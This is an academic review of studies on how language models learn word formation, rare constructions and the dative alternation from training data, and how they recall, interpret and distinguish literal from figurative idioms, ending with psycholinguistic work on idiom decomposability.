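Hofmann and colleagues tested how a model trained on ordinary text generalises from its weights. They needed a part of English where rules and remembered examples lead to different predictions, so they studied how adjectives become nouns. Matching verbs to their subjects is too regular for this, because nearly all the examples follow the rule. Turning adjectives into nouns is less regular, since *selfish* becomes *selfishness* but *sensitive* becomes *sensitivity*. How predictable the choice is depends partly on the adjective's ending. Adjectives in *-ish* take *-ness* and most in *-able* take *-ity*, while those in *-ive* and *-ous* vary.

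The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and dates from 2021. Its training text, the Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each noun appeared in it. They generated 50 nonce adjectives for each of the four endings, such as *friquish* and *cormasive*, and checked that neither the adjectives nor the nouns formed from them occurred in the Pile. They then compared the probabilities GPT-J assigned to the two possible nouns, using 12 prompts.

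Hofmann and colleagues fitted two much simpler programs to the adjectives and nouns in the Pile. The rule learner starts from individual pairs such as *sensitive* and *sensitivity*, merges similar pairs into broader rules, and records how accurate each rule is. Given a new adjective, it applies the most accurate rule that fits. Nosofsky's exemplar model keeps every pair and picks the ending whose stored adjectives have the greatest total similarity to the new one. Each program had one version that counted types and one that counted tokens. The table gives the percentage of each version's choices that matched GPT-J's.

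| Adjective ending | Nouns in the Pile, *-ity* / *-ness* | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *-able* | 11,081 / 1,034 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| *-ish* | 0 / 1,502 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| *-ive* | 4,508 / 2,438 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 62.2 | 68.8 |
| *-ous* | 1,372 / 2,450 | 65.7 | 61.3 | 61.0 | 70.3 |

All four versions gave identical predictions for the regular endings, so those results don't favour any account over another. On the variable endings, the exemplar model that counts tokens came closest to GPT-J.

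The models predicted different nouns for the made-up adjective *pepulative*. The rule learner predicted *pepulativity* because it had an accurate rule that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. The exemplar model that counts types also predicted *pepulativity*, because adjectives in *-lative* form 88 nouns in *-ity* and only 27 in *-ness*. But *pepulative* closely resembles *manipulative*, and *manipulativeness* occurs 1,544 times in the Pile, compared with 26 for *manipulativity*. The exemplar model that counts tokens therefore predicted *pepulativeness*, as did GPT-J.

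The margins are modest. Although there are only two possible answers, even the best version disagreed with GPT-J about 30% of the time on these endings. That version was significantly better than the other three for *-ous*, but for *-ive* it was not significantly better than the rule learner that counts tokens. A different rule learner might have done better than this one.

GPT-J might still use rules for the regular endings and examples for the rest. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real words. If speakers have a rule that adjectives in *-less* take *-ness*, they don't need to store *carelessness*, and it shouldn't matter how often they have heard it. The researchers took adjectives from ten classes for which only one of the two nouns occurs in the Pile, and measured how strongly GPT-J preferred that noun to the missing one. In every class, the preference was stronger for nouns that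 occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred up to 10 times.

The boost from frequency was larger in classes where *-ity* and *-ness* compete more, and a measure of that competition accounted for 75% of the variation in the size of the boost. An exemplar model predicts this, because similar words are enough to settle the choice when they all take the same suffix, and the memory of the particular word matters more when they don't.

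Differences between the tasks may explain why these findings seem to contradict the rule-following that Chan and colleagues found in small networks. In their puzzle, one feature predicted the answer perfectly. The ending *-ish* is just as reliable a predictor, and GPT-J's choices for words with that ending were almost as regular. Where no feature is that reliable, as with *-ive*, the model has to use other information. Another possible reason is that the frequency effects were in the strength of GPT-J's preference, which a test that records only the chosen answer could miss.

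### People count types and models count tokens

Hofmann and colleagues also checked how often each model matched the majority choice of their 22 English speakers. The exemplar model that counts types matched it on 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* adjectives. The version that counts tokens matched it on 70% and 52%, and GPT-J on 63% and 50%. GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, matched it least often, on 44% and 40%. The researchers concluded that people generalise over types, while the language models generalise over tokens.

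With 50 adjectives per ending, the advantage of types over tokens is three adjectives in one class and six in the other. The claim about people therefore depends heavily on earlier research, which found that people extend a word-formation pattern according to how many different words follow it. The GPT-4 result is also hard to compare with the rest, because the researchers had no access to the model's probabilities and had to prompt it to choose a noun. Hu and Levy's experiments show that prompting a model and measuring its probabilities can give different results.

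A further comparison used people's ratings of how familiar English words seem. People find a rare word like *precancellation* familiar because they know its parts. Among 2,835 words that are rare in the Pile, people gave higher ratings to those with recognisable parts. GPT-J gave those words slightly lower probabilities than the others, in line with their slightly lower frequency. Across the full list of 19,320 words, frequency accounted for 37% of the variation in people's ratings and 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities.

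*Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert* (Ravindran, 2025) quotes one of the study's authors as saying that this failure to build a human-like mental lexicon is probably one reason models need so much training text. That may be right, but the familiarity comparison is weak evidence for it. Models are trained to give each word a probability that reflects how often it occurs. People who rated *precancellation* as familiar might also say, if asked, that they would rarely expect to hear it.

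If people count types and language models count tokens, they should also differ in how they handle idioms. Some families of idioms have one very frequent member, such as *drive someone crazy*. Suppose a rival pattern has more members that resemble a new expression, but all of them are rare. People should tend to use the rival pattern, while a model should more often use the verb of the frequent idiom, as in the invented example of *round the twist*.

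The prediction holds only if the frequent idiom still counts as a member of its family. According to *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025), frequent words tend to have more senses and more peculiarities of meaning, so a word-formation pattern dominated by them should extend less successfully to rare words. An idiom that has become a unit of its own might likewise give a new expression little support. A fair test would need families whose frequent members differ in how closely they resemble the rest.

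### Removing *a beautiful five days* from the training text

Agreement between GPT-J and an exemplar model doesn't establish which examples GPT-J learned from. Removing examples from the training text tests this more directly. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, used this method to study phrases like *a beautiful five days*. The pattern has a fixed *a* or *an*, followed by open slots for an adjective, a number and a noun. It is odd because the usual order is *five beautiful days*, and because *a* doesn't normally go with a plural noun.

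The researchers trained human-scale models on the BabyLM corpus of 100 million words. They found 2,448 examples of the pattern, in about 0.02% of the corpus's utterances. They removed these, added other text to keep the total length the same, and trained new models. They tested both sets of models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the training text.

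To get an item right, a model had to score the phrase above four spoiled versions of it, such as *a five beautiful days*, *beautiful five days*, *a five days* and *a beautiful days*. Guessing would succeed on 6.25% of items. The score corrected for the frequency of the individual words:

score = (1 ÷ n) · log [ P(phrase | preceding words) ÷ P(words of the phrase, each taken on its own) ]

Here n is the length of the phrase in tokens. Without the correction, removing sentences could have changed the results just by making some words rarer.

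Models trained on the full corpus got about 70% right, and models that had seen no examples got 47%, which is substantially lower but still about two-thirds of the full-corpus score. Simple statistical models that predict each word from the previous one or three words got nothing right, so short word sequences can't explain the result.

The search might have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald replaced 300 of the examples with phrases in a scrambled order to test whether a few hundred stray examples were enough to teach a pattern. The results hardly changed. In another condition, they replaced every example with a phrase in an ungrammatical order, like *five beautiful a days*. The resulting models got 37% right on the order they were trained on and about 43% on the real English order, which was absent from their training data. Something else in English must therefore have been supporting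 the real pattern.

To find out what it was, the researchers removed other kinds of phrase along with the original examples. Removing phrases like *the beautiful five days* made almost no difference, although they share nearly all their words with the pattern. Two related groups mattered much more: phrases like *a few days*, where *a* also goes with a plural noun, and sentences like *Six months is a long time*, where a plural amount takes a singular verb. Removing a similar or greater amount of text at random did less damage. Both groups treat several things as a single quantity, as *a beautiful five days* does.

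A more superficial regularity also mattered. In the corpus, adjectives follow *a* or *an* about 14.6 times as often as numbers do, which would favour *a beautiful five* over *a five beautiful* whatever the phrase meant. When the researchers removed enough text to make the two sequences equally common, the scores also fell sharply. The models therefore relied partly on a shared treatment of quantities and partly on which kinds of word usually follow *a* or *an*. Models that had seen the pattern itself relied less on either.

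The experiment tested form rather than interpretation, but it included one restriction that depends on meaning. People reject *a blue five pencils*, apparently because *blue* describes each pencil and not the group. The models also gave such phrases low scores, even when their training data contained no examples of the pattern.

Misra and Mahowald then tested which examples help most by splitting the 2,448 sentences into two halves, one with a wide range of words in the slots and one with a narrow range. Models trained with the varied half gave higher scores to new phrases, except when the researchers split the sentences by their number words alone. Both halves had 1,224 sentences, so the benefit came from more types rather than more tokens.

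That is compatible with the claim that models count tokens, because a learner who counts tokens can also benefit from variety. If the examples are varied, a new phrase is more likely to have a close neighbour among them. The *-ity* and *-ness* experiment suggests that models give extra weight to a neighbour that occurs often, but the number of neighbours may also matter.

### The dative alternation without datives

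The question with *a beautiful five days* was whether a model accepts a pattern. Speakers also have to choose between two acceptable patterns, such as the double object construction and the *to*-dative. Length influences that choice, because English speakers prefer to put the shorter phrase first. *She gave it to the boy who had signed up for the class* therefore sounds much better than *She gave the boy who had signed up for the class it*.

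A model could learn this preference from datives, or from a general tendency in English to put short phrases before long ones. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by training small models on altered versions of about 88 million words of the BabyLM corpus. They tested each model on 2,000 pairs of sentences and correlated its preference for the double object construction with the length of the recipient relative to that of the thing given. A negative correlation means the model tends to put the shorter phrase first.

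| Datives in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In their natural order | −0.43 |
| Each one in both orders | −0.33 |
| None | −0.24 |
| None, and no similar sentences with two phrases after the verb | −0.22 |
| Each one in the opposite of its natural order | 0.03 |

The models clearly learned from datives, since reversing them was enough to cancel the preference. But more than half of the original correlation remained when the training text had no datives, and nearly as much remained without sentences like *Jack sprayed the wall with the paint*.

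Yao and colleagues then took the text without datives or similar sentences and reordered the phrases in every sentence. Models trained on text that put short phrases first preferred datives with the short phrase first. A random order produced no significant preference. When long phrases came first and the main word of each phrase came last, as it does in some languages, the models significantly preferred datives with the long phrase first. The models had applied a general word-order pattern to a construction that was absent from their training text.

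Whether the recipient was a living thing had no significant effect overall, but the effect seemed to depend on the verb. Models favoured *write me a letter* but *leave it to me*. Models that had seen no datives showed similar differences between verbs, so these differences can't come only from remembered datives.

### When indirect evidence is not enough

Later studies have found both more indirect learning and clearer limits to it. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for helpful sentences without deciding in advance what kind they should be. They trained small models on Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns from BLiMP. For each pattern, they estimated how much every training sentence had contributed, using a method called influence functions:

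influence of sentence i ≈ (1 ÷ N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

N is the number of training sentences. The vector q describes which changes to the weights would most affect the model's grammatical preference, and gᵢ describes how sentence i affects the weights. H describes how changes to different weights interact. A sentence has a large influence if it affects the weights that matter for the preference.

The researchers set aside sentences that contained the pattern itself and removed the 60,000 most influential of the others, about 2.5% of the text. New models trained without these 60,000 sentences lost more accuracy than models trained without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true of all 15 patterns, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points.

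The influential sentences shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test sentences than the random ones did, but they were much closer to the target patterns in grammatical structure. For example, *Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves* helped models match *themselves* to a more distant plural noun. The largest losses were mostly on patterns the models had barely learned, so the figures overstate how much well-learned patterns depend on such evidence.

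In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed the direct examples of four patterns from corpora of up to 5.6 billion tokens. With more training text, models kept much less of their accuracy after the removal. At 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens, accuracy fell to about chance or below for three of the four patterns. One of these patterns was the use of words such as *anymore*, which normally need a negative, as in *I'm not playing anymore*. In the largest model, removing the examples reduced accuracy on this pattern from 86% to 54%, where guessing would give 50%.

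The choice of patterns probably explains part of the difference. Sindlinger and colleagues chose patterns that seemed to depend on specific examples, such as those with a small set of special words. *A beautiful five days* has no special words, and thousands of other phrases share something with it. The amount of text may also matter, because the smallest models had not learned some of the patterns, so their performance had little room to fall. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures are uncertain.

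Sindlinger and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment in which Miyu Oba and others put nonce words into the training text. Models could learn how a new word behaves from direct evidence, such as the word followed by *loves herself*, but failed when other words came in between, as in *helping the child loves herself*. Indirect evidence can evidently help a model learn a rare pattern that resembles many common ones, but it doesn't reliably help it learn how a new word behaves.

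A related construction can raise the probability that a model gives to a sentence people reject. Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, trained models on 26 million words of conversation between children and caregivers. For verbs such as *laugh*, they removed sentences like *She made me laugh* from some models' training data and the same number of other sentences with the verb from others'. Models trained without the *made me laugh* sentences gave *Tommy laughed me* a lower probability than the other models did. The models seem to have learned from verbs like *boil* that the two constructions tend to share verbs, since people can say both *She boiled the water* and *She got the water to boil*.

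### Does exemplar-like behaviour show that exemplars are stored?

Hofmann and colleagues infer from GPT-J's behaviour that it stores nouns in its weights and generalises by analogy with them. There is good evidence that it retains information about individual nouns. For nearly 49,000 real adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile 89.5% of the time, and it did well even with *-ive*, where the ending is a poor guide to the noun. But these frequency effects come from nouns the model had already seen, so they are evidence only that it stores nouns such as *manipulativeness*, not that it uses them to choose a noun for a made-up adjective such as *pepulative*.

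The evidence about nonce adjectives is more relevant, but it has another explanation. Training adjusts the same weights for every word. Each time *manipulativeness* occurs, the adjustment makes that noun more likely and can also make *-ness* more likely after similar adjectives. A frequent noun causes many such adjustments. By the end of training, the model could favour *pepulativeness* without storing a separate record of *manipulativeness* or comparing the two words. An exemplar model, which keeps separate records, could make the same choice.

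Conversely, answers that seem to follow a rule can come from stored examples. In the puzzle with the blue circle, an exemplar model that stored every example but ignored shape would treat the blue circle as identical to the blue square and always answer *wug*. Nosofsky made a similar point about people in his reanalysis of the club experiment.

Removing examples from the training text doesn't settle the question either. If a model does worse without certain sentences, they must have mattered during training, but the model needn't have stored them. A learner who formed a general pattern from a thousand sentences and then forgot them would also do worse if it had never seen them.

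The abilities that remain after examples are deleted from the training data are more informative. Models that never saw phrases like *a beautiful five days* still got 47% right, so they could not have been comparing new phrases with stored examples of that pattern. They might have compared them with phrases like *a few days*, but only if their measure of similarity treated the two patterns as alike because both describe single quantities. The sentences that Dai and colleagues identified also resembled the target patterns more in structure than in words. A model that generalises from examples in this way must have learned some abstractions to compare them, which is close to Ambridge's revised view of human learners.

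Combining the two methods would give a sharper test. Researchers could remove *manipulativeness* and similar nouns from the training text, retrain the model and test it on *pepulative*. If it switched to *-ity*, those nouns must have influenced the original choice. To find out whether the original model still uses them after training, researchers would have to weaken its memory of *manipulativeness*. An exemplar account predicts that its choice for *pepulative* would then change, while its choices for less similar adjectives in *-ive* would stay much the same.

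## Familiar idioms: recall, context and frequency

A model that correctly explains *spill the beans* was probably trained on text containing the explanation, since dictionaries and websites for language learners explain many idioms. It might also be able to work out the meaning from the words or the surrounding sentence. Researchers have to judge from the model's answers how much of its success is recall, because they can't delete an idiom from a large commercial model's training text and retrain the model, the way Misra and Mahowald did with small ones.

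### Finishing the phrase

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model had memorised an idiom by leaving off the last word and checking whether the model supplied it. People can spill wine, water or juice, so if a model continues *crying over spilt* with *milk*, the phrase was probably in its training data. The test only works if the idiom has one plausible last word and the model needs the whole phrase to predict it. *Break a leg* is unsuitable because people also break windows and promises, and so is *it's raining cats and dogs*, because *cats* alone suggests *dogs*. Of the 814 English idioms that remained after such exclusions, the large version of GPT-2 completed 48%.

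Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization or Reasoning?*, applied the test on a much larger scale. Their dataset, MIDAS, contains 64,660 idioms, including proverbs and slang, in English, German, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Turkish. Models had to choose an idiom's meaning from five options. The four wrong options were the meanings of other idioms, two chosen because they resembled the idiom's wording and two because they resembled the right answer. Each question appeared three times with the options in a different order, and the model had to be right every time, so random guessing would succeed on fewer than 1% of questions.

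Kim and colleagues then compared equal numbers of idioms that each model could and could not finish. Separately, they tested about 3,700 idioms per language with and without an example sentence. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from GPT-4o, the strongest of their four main models in most languages. The Arabic source had no example sentences.

| Language | Idioms it could finish | Idioms it could not finish | No example sentence | With example sentence |
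|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4 | 90.4 | 91.5 | 95.2 |
| German | 92.2 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 94.6 |
| Chinese | 93.4 | 80.0 | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Korean | 83.3 | 72.9 | 75.9 | 92.4 |
| Arabic | 81.0 | 73.9 | – | – |
| Turkish | 85.9 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 90.7 |

In every language, all four models chose the right meaning more often for idioms they could finish than for those they could not, by 4 to 16 percentage points. Yet GPT-4o still chose the right meaning for 90% of the English idioms it could not finish. Either it inferred those meanings, or it had memorised more idioms than the test detected.

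### What word completion gets wrong

The test could easily miss idioms that a model has learned. GPT-4o tended to add unnecessary text when given only part of an idiom, so Kim and colleagues instructed it to act as a next-word predictor and return a single word. Hu and Levy found that a model's answer to such a request can differ from its actual predictions. A model that has learned an idiom may also continue its first few words in a different but sensible way when they appear without context.

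It can also overestimate what a model knows. Finishing a phrase is evidence that the model has learned the wording, but it may not know the meaning, just as a child can finish a line of a nursery rhyme without understanding it. The idioms a model can finish are probably also the more common ones, which people explain and discuss more often. Part of the advantage in the table may therefore come from other text the model has read about them.

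The exclusions also make the sample unusual. They left only 2,114 of the 9,766 English idioms for GPT-4o. English idioms had to have at least four words, which ruled out *kick the bucket* and *spill the beans*.

The test also cannot rank models by how much they have memorised, because it scored them differently. GPT-4o completed 67% of the English idioms, and Aya-Expanse, a smaller open model, completed 80%. Kim and colleagues suggested that larger models may not memorise more. But Aya-Expanse passed if the right word was among its five most probable continuations, whereas GPT-4o had to meet a stricter requirement, producing the word in one of five attempts at a setting designed to make the attempts nearly identical.

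### Help from the words, the sentence and reasoning

To find out whether models use an idiom's own words, Kim and colleagues asked each model to rate from 1 to 5 how far the idiom's meaning could be inferred from its parts. This differs slightly from decomposability, since a hearer might guess the meaning of *every cloud has a silver lining* without assigning part of that meaning to each word. The English idioms that GPT-4o got right had an average rating of 2.69, against 2.09 for those it got wrong. Idioms that a model got right had the higher average for every model and language, though the difference was only 0.05 for Aya-Expanse in Turkish.

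Kim and colleagues concluded that models reason from an idiom's parts. The ratings only weakly support this, because the models were given each idiom's meaning when they rated it. A model that had already learned an idiom might rate the link between its words and meaning as more obvious, just as *spill the beans* seems reasonable to somebody who has used it for years. Ratings from people who didn't know the idioms would avoid this problem.

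The example sentences raised every model's score in every language, with the largest gains where the model had done badly without them. Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, went from 37% to 69% in Turkish. An example sentence can help a model infer a meaning it never learned or recall one it learned poorly, and these scores don't distinguish the two.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. When Kim and colleagues told Qwen2.5 to think step by step in the language of the question, its scores fell in four languages and rose only in Korean and Turkish. QwQ, a version of the model that its developers trained to reason at length before answering, did best in all six languages. *Stands to Reason* (2025) found that reasoning made less difference than model size when models had to detect idioms. In *G-IdiomAlign* (2026), where models matched idioms across languages, turning on the reasoning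 mode of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-8B consistently improved their scores.

### The same words used literally

A model that has memorised an idiom's figurative meaning will seem to understand the idiom as long as people use it figuratively. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2024), in *Rolling the DICE on Idiomaticity*, therefore tested models on DICE, a dataset of 2,066 English sentences containing 402 idioms, with equal numbers of literal and figurative uses of each. The task was to classify each use as literal or figurative, so relying on the memorised meaning would give the wrong answer half the time. For instance, *against the grain* would be literal in a carpenter's warning about sanding but figurative in a description of a reluctant decision.

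In earlier datasets, the literal examples tended to change the form of the idiom, as in *He kicked the tin bucket angrily*, so a model could succeed by detecting the extra word. DICE keeps the form the same, so only the context distinguishes the literal meaning from the figurative one. GPT-4 wrote the literal sentences, and people with training in linguistics rejected any in which the figurative meaning was still possible. The figurative sentences came from existing collections and were nearly twice as long on average as the literal ones, so the two sets still differ in style.

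The table gives results for four of the 13 models, averaged over three wordings of the question. The last three columns show the percentage of idioms for which the model got every sentence of the relevant kind right.

| Model | Sentences right (%) | All figurative uses right | All literal uses right | Every use right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 69.6 | 93.2 | 24.5 | 21.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.5 | 82.6 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
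| GPT-4o | 84.3 | 69.5 | 71.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (405B) | 88.5 | 78.5 | 80.0 | 60.4 |

Mi and colleagues treat the drop from the first column to the last as evidence that models don't use context effectively. But a drop of about that size would occur even if a model's errors were scattered at random. DICE has 5.14 sentences per idiom on average, so for Llama 3.1 the expected share of idioms with no errors is roughly

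0.885^5.14 ≈ 0.53

and the model managed 60%. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 42%, and it managed 49%.

In the two middle columns, Llama 2 leaned heavily towards figurative readings, which is consistent with recognising the idiom but often giving too little weight to the rest of the sentence. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 handled literal uses about as consistently as figurative ones, which required using context. They still made many mistakes, and the wording of the question affected their results. A single worked example raised GPT-4o's score in the last column to 63.5%.

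### Frequency and sentence probability

For most of the models Mi and colleagues tested, overall accuracy had no consistent relationship with how common an idiom was, although we might expect models to do better on common idioms if repetition entrenches them. The researchers estimated frequency from enTenTen, a collection of 52 billion words of English web text. With more common idioms, the models tended to get more literal uses right but fewer figurative ones, and the two trends cancelled out.

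Mi and colleagues suggest that models have seen common expressions in both senses and default to the literal one, though they say this needs more research. Another explanation is possible because they counted expressions by searching for strings of words, which finds literal uses as well as figurative ones. Some expressions may therefore have high counts mainly because people often mean them literally, and for those a literal reading is a reasonable guess.

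The Llama models did better on sentences to which they gave a higher probability, especially literal ones. In the Flan-T5 models, this relationship was absent or reversed. A sentence's probability also depends on its topic and on the words outside the idiom, so even the Llama result may have little to do with how well a model knows the idiom. Mi and colleagues tested frequency and sentence probability in separate regressions, which don't measure the effect of one while holding the other constant.

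Web counts are only a rough guide to a model's training text. Developers filter web pages, remove duplicates and add books and other sources, often without publishing the mixture. Two idioms that are equally common on the web could therefore appear at quite different rates in the training text. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a model with public training text. In *Rethinking the Idiomaticity Decomposability Hypothesis*, Mi, Atefi and colleagues (2026) similarly used two open models, OLMo-2 and OLMo-3, and estimated how often idioms occurred in their pretraining data with a search tool called Infini-gram. They found that frequency alone could not explain how the models' internal representations of idioms developed during training, and that surprisal and decomposability also played a part.

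Infini-gram counts exact sequences, so a search for *kick the bucket* misses *kicked the bucket* unless the researcher also searches for that form. The search of enTenTen found every form of the verb, but in the wrong text. Neither count separates literal from figurative uses.

### Newer models in 18 languages

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) examines these questions together in newer models. Its dataset, MIDI, has 2,278 idioms from 18 languages and dialects, grouped by how much digital text and institutional support each has. The high-resource languages are Chinese, Japanese and Russian. The medium-resource ones are Indonesian, Vietnamese and Emirati Arabic, and the 12 low-resource ones include Yoruba, Kazakh and Tamil. English is not in the dataset.

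Native speakers wrote sentences that used each idiom figuratively and, where possible, literally. GPT-5 drafted short dialogues, which the native speakers revised or rewrote. The model being tested then had to choose between the phrase's figurative meaning, its literal meaning and two wrong answers, so guessing would give 25%. In two further tests, the right answer was always the figurative meaning. One gave the model no context, and the other gave it the context and the idiom's meaning in English. Each cell below gives the percentage correct for high-, medium- and low-resource languages, in that order.

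| What the model had to do | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Give the figurative meaning, without context | 97.8 / 94.4 / 84.0 | 98.8 / 97.7 / 92.5 |
| Interpret a figurative use in context | 97.0 / 97.2 / 86.7 | 98.6 / 99.2 / 94.8 |
| Do the same with the meaning supplied | 98.2 / 98.5 / 95.6 | 98.9 / 99.7 / 97.5 |
| Interpret a literal use in context | 35.2 / 76.8 / 58.9 | 40.2 / 72.1 / 52.9 |

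Recall seems to be nearly enough for figurative uses. Both models got most of the idioms right without context, and adding context made little difference. Supplying the meaning raised GPT-5.2's score by 9 points in the low-resource languages, where it had the most room to improve. A model given the meaning in English mostly has to find the matching option, although Almheiri and colleagues call this condition a test of reasoning.

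The literal scores are low, especially in the languages with the most training text. When the researchers offered the models both correct meanings with no context, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the figurative meaning over the literal one by 79 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 did so by 55. Preferring the figurative meaning is a sensible default, since people seldom ask what a familiar phrase means when they intend it literally. The models went wrong by keeping to this default when the context contradicted it. Mixtral, an older open model, had almost no preference and interpreted more literal uses correctly than any other model, 64% overall.

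Some of the errors may come from the test itself. The researchers wrote the answer options for the dialogues and reused them for the sentences, where the literal option didn't always fit, particularly in Japanese. This may also partly explain why models did better with dialogues. The high figures for the medium group are based on few literal items, because the Vietnamese idioms had no literal uses.

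Native speakers, however, did much better, averaging 94% on a tenth of the idioms in nine languages, while the better of the two commercial models in each language averaged 81%. Most of the questions must therefore have had a clear answer. The comparison left out Chinese, which supplies nearly half of the high-resource idioms, so it is less informative about the lowest scores in the table.

These models struggled with literal uses, whereas GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 coped with them in DICE. This may be because the languages differ, but the questions differ too. In DICE, the model has to say whether a use is literal or figurative, so the
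question itself prompts it to consider both. *What does this phrase mean?* does not. The models may be able to recognise a literal use but often fail to check for one. Asking both questions about the same sentences would show whether the wording explains the difference.

### Old sayings and new ones

Another way to estimate recall is to compare existing expressions with new ones of the same kind. *Reasoning or Memorization* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this with *xiehouyu*, Chinese two-part sayings. The speaker gives the first part, such as "Confucius moving house", and the hearer supplies the second. Confucius would have nothing but books to move, and the word for "book" sounds like the word for "lose", so the saying describes someone who keeps losing.

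The researchers used existing sayings from a dictionary and 243 new ones written by linguistics students, all with puns of this kind. Native speakers, choosing from four answers, got 71.5% of the unfamiliar existing sayings right and 68.6% of the new ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 95.8% on the existing sayings but 64.9% on the new ones, which suggests that it had memorised many rare sayings. Scores fell by an average of 23.6 points for six leading Chinese models and 5.1 points for six American ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 80.2% to 72.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 85.1% to 83.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 92% on both sets.

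Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is good evidence that a model can interpret a saying it has never seen, and do so better than most people. The model may still have memorised many of the old ones. Hu and colleagues point out that the drop is only a lower limit on memorisation, because a model that can solve the puns without memorised answers will show no drop however many it has stored.

Recall could also help a model with the new sayings. The students based most of them on existing sayings and reused the pun. One student turned a saying about a nephew who holds a lantern for his uncle into one about a nephew with a shield. A model that remembered the original would have an advantage with the new one. Bybee likewise thinks speakers extend a construction by copying a particular phrase they remember, so recall and inference are not always alternatives.

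Low scores on proverbs also need careful interpretation. In *WISDOM* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.325 out of 1 when sorting proverbs by theme, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.348. But the test accepted only one theme for each proverb, and a proverb about a loyal friend could belong under friendship or morality.

### Do these results support construction grammar?

Construction grammar predicts that people, and perhaps models, will know frequent idioms better than rare ones, but so does almost any theory in which learners keep track of statistics. Even a program that recorded only which words tend to follow which would complete common idioms more reliably. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting common sequences, so a frequency effect on word completion is no reason to prefer construction grammar to rival theories.

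An exemplar model that counts tokens would predict the preference for figurative meanings. A learner may have stored only a few literal uses of an idiom but hundreds of figurative ones with the same words. A new literal use closely resembles the stored literal ones, but in Nosofsky's formula the number of figurative uses can outweigh that better match in context, as the many repetitions of *drive someone crazy* did in the invented example of *round the twist*. Such a model also predicts that more experience with figurative uses will make literal ones harder. The low literal scores in Chinese, Japanese and Russian fit that prediction, although the languages differ in many ways besides the amount of text.

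However, a learner without any stored examples could make the same mistakes if it assumed that idioms are usually figurative and gave too little weight to the surrounding sentence. DICE also seems to show the opposite pattern, since models did better on literal uses of the more common expressions. The conflict may come from counting strings without separating their meanings. For a construction grammarian, *against the grain* in a workshop and in an argument are different pairings of form and meaning, so they should be counted separately.

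Researchers could count literal and figurative uses of idioms separately in the training text of an open model. They could choose pairs of idioms that are equally common as strings but differ in how often people mean them figuratively. If only the frequency of the string matters, a model should misread both idioms in a pair equally often. If its errors instead depend on how often each idiom is figurative, then frequency must strengthen links between words, contexts and interpretations. Other statistical theories could also explain that result, but only if they let the learner connect a form with its meaning in context.

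## Whether idioms are stored whole or built from their parts

Somebody who says *kick the bucket* might retrieve the whole phrase from memory, like a long word, or might choose *kick* and *bucket* separately and combine them. Linguists have never settled on one answer. *A phraseo-lexical analysis of idioms* (Sailer and Bargmann, 2021) describes formal theories as alternating between treating an idiom as a unit and giving its words some independence. Construction grammar allows both, because speakers can store a phrase as well as the words inside it. Psychologists have tried to find out which of these stored items people use, and researchers have more recently looked for similar evidence inside language models.

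### Decomposability as an explanation of flexibility

In *Idioms*, Nunberg, Sag and Wasow (1994) argue that linguists were wrong to equate idioms with expressions whose meaning doesn't come from their parts. The meaning of *pull strings* is conventional, but each word carries part of it. They call such idioms idiomatically combining expressions, and distinguish them from idiomatic phrases such as *kick the bucket* and *saw logs*, whose words carry no part of the meaning. If *strings* refers to something, a speaker has a reason to modify it or move it within the sentence.

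Gibbs and Nayak (1989), in *Psycholinguistic studies on the syntactic behavior of idioms*, tested whether speakers' beliefs about how an idiom's parts contribute to its meaning predict which grammatical changes they accept. Participants compared a changed idiom, such as *The law was laid down by John*, with a paraphrase of the original and judged how similar the meanings were. Across six experiments, idioms whose parts contributed to the meaning kept that meaning better when changed than idioms like *kick the bucket* did.

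The same group then tried replacing words in idioms. In *Speakers' assumptions about the lexical flexibility of idioms*, Gibbs, Nayak and colleagues (1989) first had 24 students sort 40 idioms into three classes. In normally decomposable idioms, such as *pop the question*, the words relate fairly directly to what they stand for. In abnormally decomposable idioms, such as *carry a torch*, the link is a metaphor, with the torch standing for warm feelings. The third class was nondecomposable idioms. Another 36 students rated from 1 to 7 how well a paraphrase of the original idiom fitted each version with a replaced word.

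| Change | Normally decomposable | Abnormally decomposable | Nondecomposable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.44 | 5.42 | 5.35 |
| New verb (*punt the bucket*) | 3.52 | 3.61 | 3.21 |
| New noun (*kick the pail*) | 4.10 | 3.67 | 3.20 |
| Both (*punt the pail*) | 3.23 | 3.10 | 2.50 |

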